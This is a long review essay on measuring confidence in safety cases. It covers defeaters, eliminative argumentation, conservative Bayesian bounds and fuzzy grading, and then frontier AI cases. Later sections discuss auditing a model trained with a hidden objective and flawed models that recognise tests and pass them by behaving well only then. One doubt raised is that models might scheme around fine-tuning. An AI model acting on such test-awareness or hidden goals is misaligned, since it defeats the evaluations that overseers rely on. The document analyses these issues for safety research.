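Graydon and Holloway warn that readers may trust an untested number more than an equally untested description, a danger they call the fallacy of overprecision. An uncertain number may still seem better than none, because regulators have to decide whether a system may go into service even when nobody has good source data. Graydon and Holloway are also unconvinced by the argument that calculations are at least systematic, because a systematic method can still be wrong and a qualitative review can be systematic too.

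Bloomfield and Rushby argue for numbers by citing the "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs, which shows that vague words can mislead too. A figure, even a wrong one, would have exposed the disagreement about what the phrase meant. The episode supports asking assessors to state their beliefs as numbers, but it gives little reason to treat those numbers as measurements.

A decision does not always require a confidence figure. A regulator can ask for more evidence, restrict how the operator uses the system, or refuse permission. Several approaches are meant to support such decisions with fewer or rougher expert numbers.

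### Looking for doubts before calculating

In Assurance 2.0, assessors reach a yes-or-no judgement on the argument before anyone calculates confidence in it. For a yes, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires assessors to check that every step is deductive and to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. They look for such doubts by searching for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an argument step. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report is inconsistent about whether the logical check or the search for defeaters comes first.

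An assessor may suspect that the engineers of system S overlooked hazard C. The assessor then attaches a defeater to the side-claim "the hazard list is complete". Until somebody investigates, that side-claim is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it, including "system S is safe". If hazard C turns out to be real, the engineers have to change the system or the argument, or show that the risk is small enough to accept the defeater as a residual doubt. If hazard C cannot arise, the side-claim regains its support, and the defeater stays on record in the case for the next person with the same worry.

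Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, present defeaters as a guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wartime example in the paper on confidence shows how a doubt can expose a mistake without any probabilities. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But all the data came from planes that had survived. Planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where the returning planes had fewer holes. A panel of experts might have given 90% confidence to the claim that the fuselage needed the armour, and no calculation based on that figure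 would have revealed the mistake.

According to *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides from Rushby's institute, SRI, assessors still use calculated doubt to track the weak parts of an argument, assess residual risks and compare arguments for systems that need different levels of assurance, but not to make overall decisions. For example, developers of less critical aircraft software can skip some of the detailed requirements that DO-178C demands for critical software. A calculation could help them judge how much confidence they lose in return for the lower cost.

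Even these limited uses require estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts choose from a verbal scale, on which "neutral" stands for a probability of 0.5, "confident" for 0.9 and "very confident" for 0.99. Keynes's measure of the strength of evidence is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. If evidence moves an expert from neutral to confident, the measure is log₁₀(0.9/0.5) = 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". But for an expert who starts at neutral, the measure can't exceed log₁₀(1/0.5) = 0.30, so 0.26 is close to the maximum. Good's measure gives 0.95 for the same change and has no maximum. To judge whether evidence is strong, assessors therefore need to understand the measure as well as supply the judgements.

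The yes-or-no judgements in Assurance 2.0 are inputs too, since somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. The method therefore needs much the same knowledge as a numerical one, but fewer figures. Its main advantage is that engineers can use a specific doubt to decide what to investigate.

BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for safety-critical systems, gives some practical support for this. It reports finding more than twenty previously missed problems through one of its assurance cases, without using a Bayesian network. One was that programmers had changed code after a review but had not always published new static analysis results. Some of the programmers had been uneasy about this but had no way to report so minor a concern. This is the company's own account, and it includes no comparison with another method.

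Hafver and colleagues go further and avoid probabilities. They rate each claim at the bottom of the argument as true, false or uncertain. To rate a claim true or false, an assessor needs consistent evidence with an uncontroversial interpretation, from a trusted source and by a recognised method. Without such evidence, the assessor may assume a claim that somebody can control or monitor. Every other claim is uncertain, and one uncertain claim can make the top claim uncertain.

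An example from Hafver and colleagues compares a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs with human inspectors. The tool matched experts who looked at the same photographs, but experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure itself. That doubt alone leaves the top claim uncertain, which seems right, but a trivial doubt would have had the same effect. Hafver and colleagues tolerate this drawback because they think nobody should accept an argument with any uncertainty left. They considered using probabilities to rank the doubts, but advise against it because it would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

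### Counting the doubts that remain

Eliminative argumentation builds the whole assessment around defeaters. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, express confidence as the number of doubts that engineers have eliminated out of the number they have identified. They illustrate this with a medical device and the claim "keypad markings are unambiguous". The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs that show no user errors. The analyst lists six reasons why this might not be enough:

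- The reviewers may have looked at an old design.
- The review process may have been poor.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity.
- The users in the trials may have been untypical.
- The conditions of use may have been untypical.

The engineers have eliminated all but the last two doubts, so confidence in the claim is "4 out of 6". This is not a probability of 67%. Goodenough and colleagues point out in their earlier report that 2 out of 4 is different from 1 out of 2, because it leaves two doubts to resolve instead of one. A score of 0 out of 6 would mean that nobody has eliminated any of the doubts, not that the claim is false.

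The analyst needs no probabilities for this method, but has to list doubts and decide when each one is settled. As with a hazard list, nobody can count the items the analyst didn't think of. A careless analyst who lists two doubts and settles both therefore gets a perfect score, while a careful one who lists ten and settles eight does not.

The count also leaves out how much each doubt matters. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, imagines a claim that rests on a test report. One doubt is that the engineers tested the wrong version of the software. Another is that a random memory error changed the report while somebody was writing it. Settling either one gives a score of 1 out of 2, although the first is far more serious. In the keypad example, the two remaining doubts may well matter more than some of the four that the engineers settled.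 If the trials involved only young technicians in a quiet office, they are weak evidence of how tired nurses would use the keypad on a dark ward.

Graydon traces the problem to a change in an idea from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who ranked scientific hypotheses by how many tests in a fixed series they survived. The series started with the circumstances most likely to refute a hypothesis, and each test repeated the earlier ones with one more circumstance added. A hypothesis that survived four tests therefore always had better support than a similar one that survived three. Defeaters in an assurance case have no such order, so an argument that scores 5 out of 6 may be weaker than one that scores 4 out of 6.

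Goodenough and colleagues reply that developers would not bother to list trivial doubts, and that readers should look at the number of doubts left, not the total. The first reply addresses padding, but analysts can also count doubts differently in good faith. In one example from Goodenough and colleagues, a single test runs three of a program's four blocks of code and one of its two paths. An analyst who counts blocks has removed 3 of 4 doubts, and one who counts paths has removed 1 of 2. Both have one doubt left, which supports the second reply, but they agree only because the untested path adds a single untested block. If it added three, the first analyst would have three doubts left and the second would still have one.

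The score becomes more misleading if somebody turns it back into a probability. Duan and colleagues, whose proposal Graydon also reviews, use the numbers of settled and remaining doubts as the two parameters of a beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain proportion. With four settled doubts and two remaining, its mean is 0.67. If the analyst adds four trivial doubts and settles them all, the mean rises to 0.80, although the two doubts that matter are still open.

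For these reasons, the list is more useful than the score. An engineer who reads that the trials used atypical users knows what to do next, and a score of "4 out of 6" gives no further help.

### Assuming the least favourable case

Conservative Bayesian inference uses probabilities but requires very few from experts. The expert states one or two limited beliefs. After a period of failure-free operation, the analyst reports the most pessimistic prediction consistent with those beliefs. One example is the earlier prediction for a program that an assessor was 90% confident had no faults.

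Bloomfield and Rushby explain why aviation needs such a method. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that none is expected in the lifetime of all airliners of one type, which means a rate of about one in a billion per hour. Testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, to show this. Even testing 1,000 copies at once would take more than a century. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50%.

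Prior confidence changes the calculation. Let p be the expert's confidence that the system has no critical faults. If it does have faults, let s be the chance that it would still get through n hours without a failure. Assuming a constant failure rate, the chance that it would survive another k × n hours as well is s^(k+1). After n hours without a failure, the probability of k × n more is therefore

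(p + (1 − p) × s^(k+1)) / (p + (1 − p) × s).

Nobody knows s, so the analyst uses the value that gives the lowest result. As in the earlier example, this value lies between the extremes, and mixing several values of s can't lower the result further.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the case of 95% prior confidence and say that n hours without a failure make another 10 × n likely. With p = 0.95 and k = 10, the worst value of s is about 0.78, and the formula gives 0.953/0.989, or 96.4%. Other levels of prior confidence give these guarantees:

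| Confidence that there are no critical faults | Chance of another n hours without failure | Chance of another 10 × n hours without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | at least 98.7% | at least 96.4% |
| 90% | at least 97.4% | at least 92.7% |
| 50% | at least 82.8% | at least 59.6% |

Most of the guarantee in the last column comes from the expert's judgement. Someone who is 95% confident that a system has no critical faults must believe, before any test, that it has at least a 95% chance of never failing critically. The n hours of testing raise this figure by only 1.4 percentage points for the longer period.

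Assessors can build up the evidence in stages, an idea that Bloomfield and Rushby credit to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini. At first, an airline needs assurance only for the first few aircraft and the first few months, so 10,000 hours of testing might be enough. With 95% prior confidence, those hours support the first 100,000 hours of flight. If no critical failure occurs, the total of 110,000 hours supports another 1.1 million, and five rounds would take the total past a billion. Each round assumes that the software and its use have not changed in any way that matters.

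The method does more for experts with limited confidence when the requirement is less extreme. The 2007 bound by Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright is harsh because it allows for a system that fails every time, but a few successful demands make that possibility very unlikely. Let x be the doubt about the claim, y the claimed failure probability and q the failure probability if the claim is false. After n demands without a failure, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most the largest value, over all q above y, of

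((1 − x) × y × (1 − y)^n + x × q × (1 − q)^n) / ((1 − x) × (1 − y)^n + x × (1 − q)^n).

With no tests, the worst q is 1 and the result is the 2007 bound. For the claim "at most 1 in 10,000", the formula gives:

| Confidence in the claim | No tests | 100 demands without failure | 1,000 demands without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 99 | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 9,600 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 7,200 |
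| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 350 | 1 in 2,600 |

This answers much of the source-data objection for claims of this kind. Without tests, an expert who states 99% confidence when 90% would be right makes the bound look ten times better than it should. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the same mistake makes the bound look only about a third better. The expert's confidence in the claim must still be above zero, because otherwise no number of successful tests gives a bound.

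However, the tests must resemble the demands that the system will meet in service, and the test oracle must recognise failures. Suppose there is a 1% chance, unrelated to the quality of the system, that the oracle would miss every failure. For an expert with 90% confidence in the claim, the bound after 1,000 demands then worsens from 1 in 7,200 to about 1 in 750. An assessor who relies on this method therefore needs a figure for the oracle's trustworthiness, which is rarely easier to find than the expert's confidence.

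### Words in place of numbers

An assessor who cannot choose between 0.70 and 0.75 may still be willing to call confidence "high". *Certus* describes a language that calculates with such words by treating them as fuzzy sets, to which a value can belong partly. In the paper's illustration, confidence values from 0.6 to 0.8 count fully as high, those from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 0.9 count partly, and all others do not count. The language has seven standard grades, from "zero" to "certain".

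For each argument step, the user writes a rule that sets the grade of the conclusion. The paper's worked example concerns a car's adaptive cruise control and the claim that it does not make the car less safe while it is disengaged. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The assessor has medium confidence in the analysis showing that a hardware interlock, which blocks signals from a disengaged cruise control, is very unlikely to fail. This gives medium confidence that the interlock works.
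2. The assessor has very high confidence in an inspection of the source code. A rule limits the result to high, because an inspection alone cannot justify more.
3. A standard rule averages the grades for the interlock and the software and rounds down, which gives medium.
4. The assessor has very low confidence in a defeater, that the cruise control might affect the car through some unintended electronic route. This gives high confidence that no such route exists.
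5. Because that grade is high enough, a final rule passes on the medium from the third step as confidence in the top claim.

A Bayesian network for the same argument had given 0.39, which Diemert and Weber consider consistent with their result, if a little low.

The user supplies a grade for each piece of evidence and a rule for each argument step. The rules take the place of weights and inference strengths, so the user still makes those judgements, but in a form that is easier to read. A reviewer can object to the limit on code inspection more easily than to an entry in a probability table. Reusing rules reduces the effort, though a rule that suits one step may not suit another.

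A readable rule can still hide a problem. If confidence in the interlock analysis drops from medium to low, confidence that the interlock works also becomes low. The average of low and high is still medium, so the grade for the top claim does not change. That might be acceptable if the software alone could keep the car safe, but not if the car needs both protections. Somebody has to decide which is true and write the rule accordingly.

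Words can also mislead. "High" confidence in the Certus illustration centres on 0.7, while "confident" on Bloomfield and Rushby's scale means 0.9, so two assessors who agree that their confidence is high may mean different probabilities. Certus defines its words as numerical ranges, which reduces this danger if everyone looks them up. But an assessor who uses the ranges correctly is still estimating a probability, only less precisely. If assessors tend to be overconfident, they will choose "very high" too often, just as they would choose 0.95 too often.

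### Evidence that decisions improve

None of these works reports a controlled comparison in which assessors made better decisions with one of the four approaches than without it. In 2016, Graydon knew of no published study showing that counts of defeaters have a benefit, or that the benefit outweighs the harm from misreading them. *Certus* lists studies of usability and trustworthiness as future work. For Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby offer arguments and worked examples. They also mention that Millet and colleagues successfully used eliminative argumentation on real systems, including one that protects CERN's particle collider. This shows that engineers can apply the approach to a large system, but not that another approach would have missed the problems it found.

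Unlike the other three methods, conservative Bayesian inference gives a result that is mathematically guaranteed if the expert's beliefs and the assumptions about testing are right, so an experiment would have to check those inputs. Practitioners' preference for qualitative methods does not show whether the other three lead to right decisions, since people can prefer a method that leads them to wrong ones.

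A useful trial would be much easier to run than a study of accidents. Researchers could plant known flaws in realistic safety cases and ask assessors whether to accept them. If 40% of assessors rejected a flawed case after an ordinary review and 65% did after a structured search for defeaters, a trial with about 60 assessors in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some of the cases would have to be sound, because otherwise an assessor who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

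## Confidence figures in safety cases for advanced AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares confidence in a safety claim to a weather forecaster's record. If she is right 19 times out of 20 when she forecasts sun, people can be 95% confident in her next forecast of sun. Steve Barrett and five co-authors wanted a similar figure for the claim that deploying an advanced AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, but nobody who assesses such a model has a comparable record.

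Operating records provide weak support for confidence figures in advanced AI, partly because the models change so quickly. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving 55%. A year of safe operation by the first model is weak evidence about the second, and developers replace each version before it builds up a long record. Users also connect the same model to different tools, so even its exposure is hard to define.

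No standard sets out how much assurance work a given level of risk requires for advanced AI, as DO-178C does for aircraft software and ISO 26262 does for car electronics. The European Union's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers of the most capable models, but doesn't define the term. After a workshop with 22 specialists, Jackson, Raman and colleagues reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that there was no consensus on what the state of the art is. They add that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, but that nobody can do this for a general-purpose model in open-ended use.

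### A case about cyberattacks

Barrett's team worked from a published template for an inability argument, which is an argument that a model is too weak to cause the harm in question. Such an argument no longer works once a model becomes capable enough. The template contains two claims, that the model would not help attackers with familiar kinds of attack and that it poses no risk of new kinds. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the second claim relies on monitoring after release.

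The team analysed a small fragment of that part of the argument, the claim that the developer would take the model offline within seven days of a new type of attack. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The fragment has seven inputs: a piece of evidence and a side-claim for each of the three stages, and a further side-claim that the stages follow one another without delay.

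The team made up values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the seven inputs as an illustration, so the results don't describe a real system. Multiplying the values gives a confidence of 0.17. Subtracting the summed doubts from 1 gives a negative number, which the team rounds up to zero. To reach 95% for the fragment, every input would need about 99.3% under either rule. That figure doesn't depend on the made-up values, and it rises with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, each would need 99.95%. Confirming that an assessor's 99.3% ratings are justified would take about 430 independent resolved claims with none false.

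The fragment also has weaknesses that no calculation would reveal. Hackers sometimes go undetected for weeks, and executives may hesitate to shut down a profitable product. Barrett's team records both doubts as defeaters. Late detection also undermines the fragment's damage estimate, which is based on losses in the seven days after detection and so omits any earlier damage.

To decide which doubt to investigate first, the team adds the probability that the doubt is justified to the confidence gained if it proves unfounded, then divides the sum by the effort required. Undetected attacks score 1.38 and reluctance to shut down scores 0.85. The formula is odd because it counts the gain in full however likely the doubt is to be justified, even though there is a gain only if the doubt is unfounded. In this example the gains (0.08 and 0.03) are too small to affect the scores much.

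### Language models as the expert panel

To find a repeatable way to estimate such probabilities, Barrett's team ran a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. Each copy gave a probability, received a summary of the panel's answers and then revised its estimate. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was a weighted average that favoured the copies whose answers had changed least between rounds. Unlike the Classical Model's weights, these depend on how steady a copy's answers were, and steady answers are not necessarily accurate.

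The team tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions posted after 1 December 2023 on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have included the answers. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, even though the forecasters could use more recent news. Its members also disagreed more on questions that the panel got wrong, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

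Few confidence methods have been tested against known outcomes, so this one deserves some credit. But the panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters, which can improve calibration without helping to distinguish true claims from false ones. None of the questions asked whether a claim in a safety case was true, so Bolger and Rowe's doubt about whether skill on one kind of question carries over to another fully applies here.

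The team then asked the panel about eight doubts in the cyber template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, which was that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten complete runs, the standard deviation of each estimate was only 4 to 7 percentage points.

This spread measures reproducibility. An outsider who repeats the procedure will get nearly the same figure, which is useful when a developer assesses its own product. The spread doesn't show that the figure is accurate, because fifty copies of one model share the same training and misconceptions, and all ten runs repeat them. For the Metaculus questions, the team also calculated wider intervals by assuming that each estimate carried as much information as ten observations. On that assumption, and starting from a uniform prior, an estimate of 70% has a 95% interval of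 about 39% to 89%.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, later tested stronger models on questions closer to the subject. They used three sets of hacking tasks on which other researchers had already scored various AI agents. They hid one score at a time and asked a panel of five simulated experts to predict it from the remaining scores and descriptions. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 points, compared with 12 to 20 points from always guessing the average of the other scores.

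Panel members also gave a plausible range for each score, but these ranges were much less reliable than the best guesses. Depending on the benchmark, only 39% to 80% of them contained the true value. Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat the ranges as calibrated intervals. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants a confidence figure, because the ranges express how sure the panel is.

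Feedback between rounds can also hide disagreement. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of ransomware, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points before feedback and 0.5 afterwards. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 afterwards. An analyst who uses a single model would therefore see the panel converge and miss most of the disagreement.

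A language-model panel makes mistakes in the questions easier to find. One briefing said that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that the payment is $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but four of the five members of each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the misreading in the written reasoning, reworded the question and reran it. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human median. Reconvening a human panel for this would have taken weeks. But as Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge, nobody can observe the true values of the risks, so tests on related quantities can only partly validate the estimates.

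### From benchmark scores to risk estimates

Another group of researchers models the harm directly instead of calculating confidence in an argument. A developer could cite the results as evidence in a safety case.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI model's help. For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts had to assume that it was the hardest task the model could solve. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these tasks. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. They raised it to 30–35% for the models of the time and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

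Only five experts produced the figures for the harder tasks. Nine took part, but two left halfway through and the researchers excluded two more who had misread the question. The remaining five were divided between two discussion groups. On the second-hardest task, one group's final answers were 55%, 60% and 60%, while both members of the other group answered 33%. The first group thought that a model with such skills would make up for what many criminals lack, while the second thought that real malware work is much messier than a self-contained exercise. The average of the five answers is 48%, although no expert gave an answer between 33% and 55%.

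Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group, and one member moved from 40% to 55%. But the two groups reached different answers to the most important question, how far success on a test carries over to a real attack. Murray and colleagues conclude that more exercises of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement, and recommend studies that directly measure how much AI helps attackers.

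The full method appeared in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate yearly damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage when it does. They estimate each factor first without AI and then for AI models at several levels of benchmark performance. For every estimate, an expert gives a best guess, a low and a high value, and a confidence that the truth lies between them. A simulation then combines the answers. The inputs differ greatly in how much data they rest on:

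| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores and human solving times | Measurement |
| Attack rates, success and damage without AI | Incident data and case studies, adjusted by experts |
| Order of difficulty, where a benchmark doesn't record it | A language model's ranking, checked by an expert |
| Effect of a given score on each factor | Judgement by experts or language models |
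| Which steps an attack needs and how they depend on each other | The modellers' choice |

The fourth row, which connects the AI model to the harm, is based entirely on judgement, so measuring benchmark scores more precisely would not make that connection more reliable.

The researchers ran one small test, without AI, of the judgement behind the figures. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, having deliberately falsified three of them along with the reasons given. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. The reviewer was also comparing the estimates with his own opinion, since nobody knows the true probabilities.

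Murray and colleagues set the leakage factor, which would account for attack routes missing from the model, to zero for simplicity. They also expect to underestimate the total risk where rare, very large losses make up much of it. Both make the calculated risk too low, whereas a safety case should err towards overestimating it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one, ransomware aimed at small companies, because that alone required 50 estimates from each expert. A language model simulating five experts supplied estimates for all nine kinds of attack, and one human expert checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

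In the ransomware comparison, the language model panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The panels' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places. Such gaps arise easily because the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage are each 54% lower, the total is ten times lower. The human experts were not consistently careful either. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability.

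According to the models, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers so that experts could see precisely where they disagree, which is a reasonable use for figures of this quality.

### Audits and trials

Researchers can test an AI audit much as Basili and Selby tested code readers, by giving people a system with a known flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could question the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data.

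An assessor can learn from this exercise that a clean result from an outside auditor with limited access deserves less weight. But the exercise doesn't give a general detection rate, because all four teams looked for the same flaw in the same model. To estimate one, an assessor would need results from audits of models with many kinds of flaws, including some like those ordinary training might produce by accident, and of models without flaws.

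A randomised trial tested more directly whether real-world help can be inferred from test scores. By mid-2025, AI models did well on written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory, some with access to such models and the others with only the internet. About 5% of those with access to the models and 7% of the others completed the core set of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. Anyone who had inferred from the test scores that the models would help novices in the laboratory would have been too confident.

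The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless. So few people finished in either group that AI help would have had to more than triple the completion rate for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The result also applies only to novices, and to models that developers have since replaced. All direct measurements of AI have this last problem, because a good trial takes months to run and analyse, and by then people need to know about a different model.

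### When a model suspects a test

A test result supports a claim about deployment only when combined with the side-claim that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. A flawed model that recognises a test and behaves well for that reason will pass it.

The effect on confidence can be large. Suppose a test catches 90% of flawed models that suspect nothing, sound models pass 99% of the time, and an assessor starts at 0.5. If every flawed model that recognises the test passes it, the results are:

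| Flawed models that recognise the test | Flawed models that pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.91 |
| Half | 55% | 0.64 |
| Nine in ten | 91% | 0.52 |

More tests of the same kind would add little confidence. In the middle row, passing a second test raises it only from 0.64 to 0.66, because the models that recognised the first test will probably recognise the second.

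A model may remark that it is being tested and still act the same way elsewhere, or it may notice the test without saying so. An assessor therefore can't tell directly which row of the table applies. Comparing the model's behaviour in tests with records of its real use would help, but those records exist only after release, and a rare kind of misconduct may not appear in them for a long time.

### Forecasts that have since resolved

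Several expert forecasts about AI have proved badly wrong about the speed of progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

A later study by the same institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), combined forecasts of AI ability and harm. The typical expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and thought it would rise to 1.5% once an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected a model to do this after 2030, but tests showed that one had already done it by April 2025.

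The forecast of ability was therefore wrong by at least five years, but it will be a long time before we can tell whether the forecast of harm was right. The chance of five years without such an epidemic is 93% if the yearly risk is 1.5% and 98.5% if it is 0.3%, so five years without one would hardly favour either figure. The experts underestimated AI's progress, but this doesn't show that they underestimate its dangers, since the harm depends on what people do with the ability and how well others defend against them.

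### Probabilities of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make an argument close to Graydon and Holloway's. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but no set of past cases resembles extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate the risk of an asteroid strike, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. The third is personal judgement, and they see no way to show that anyone is skilled at judging such events.

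The Brier score penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is 1 in 10,000 overstates the probability a hundredfold, but this adds only about 0.0001 to their average penalty per question. Ordinary forecasting tournaments would not reveal the error, yet it could completely change a policy that depends on the figure.

In their case for quantitative risk modelling, Murray and colleagues point out that a numerical prediction can be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, modellers have to revise it, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is consistent with almost any outcome. This check works for cybercrime, where losses recur every year, but not for extinction, because nobody would be alive to compare the prediction with the outcome.

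Another reply is that governments, like safety regulators, have to judge the risk somehow, since doing nothing is also a decision. In answer, Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That is good advice where such policies exist, but it gives less guidance on an expensive measure, such as a long halt to development, that would be worthwhile only if the risk is high. Someone then has to judge whether the risk is that high, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a precise percentage would not make that judgement better founded.

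### Two proposals from 2026

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that developers of advanced AI start their safety cases too late. In many published examples, the argument is that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe mainly because of decisions people made throughout its design, although engineers also test its engines against bird strikes. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to cover a system's whole life in the same way, including changes to training that limit what a model can contribute to chemical or biological weapons.

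Feakins and colleagues also question why anyone expects safety cases to work for AI. Influential papers recommend safety cases because nuclear power, aviation and other industries have long used them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this reason fails if AI developers adopt the name without the methods, because those industries' record is at best a baseline for safety cases built the same way.

The proposal would help with models that recognise tests, because a record of what went into training doesn't depend on how the model behaves when tested. It would not provide the missing figures, because an assessor would still need to know how much a particular change to training reduces the risk, and researchers would have to measure that for each technique. Ryan Greenblatt, a critic of AI safety cases, would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer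 that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence throughout development, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

The other proposal concerns the decision-maker. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that developers under time pressure will use AI to write safety cases that read well but that nobody really understands. A polished case used to be reasonable evidence that its writers knew the system, but it may not be any longer.

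They propose two documents. An "Understanding Basis" explains why the safety argument is adequate for the decision. It shows that the argument is consistent, rests on facts and agrees with outside knowledge, or explains why it doesn't. It also lists the argument's simplifications and defends each as close enough to the truth. In a "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker claims to understand the decision, its framing, the system in its setting and the safety argument. For each of these, the decision-maker must show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and must state what they do not understand and whether it matters.

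None of this needs a probability, but a decision-maker's predictions could provide some useful data. If a decision-maker forecast how the system would do in a test that nobody had run yet, the result would be known within days, and forecasts over many decisions would form a track record. Barrett and colleagues tried the approach on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that it changed the design of the system as well as the argument for it. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone, so it is unknown whether people who pass would make better decisions.
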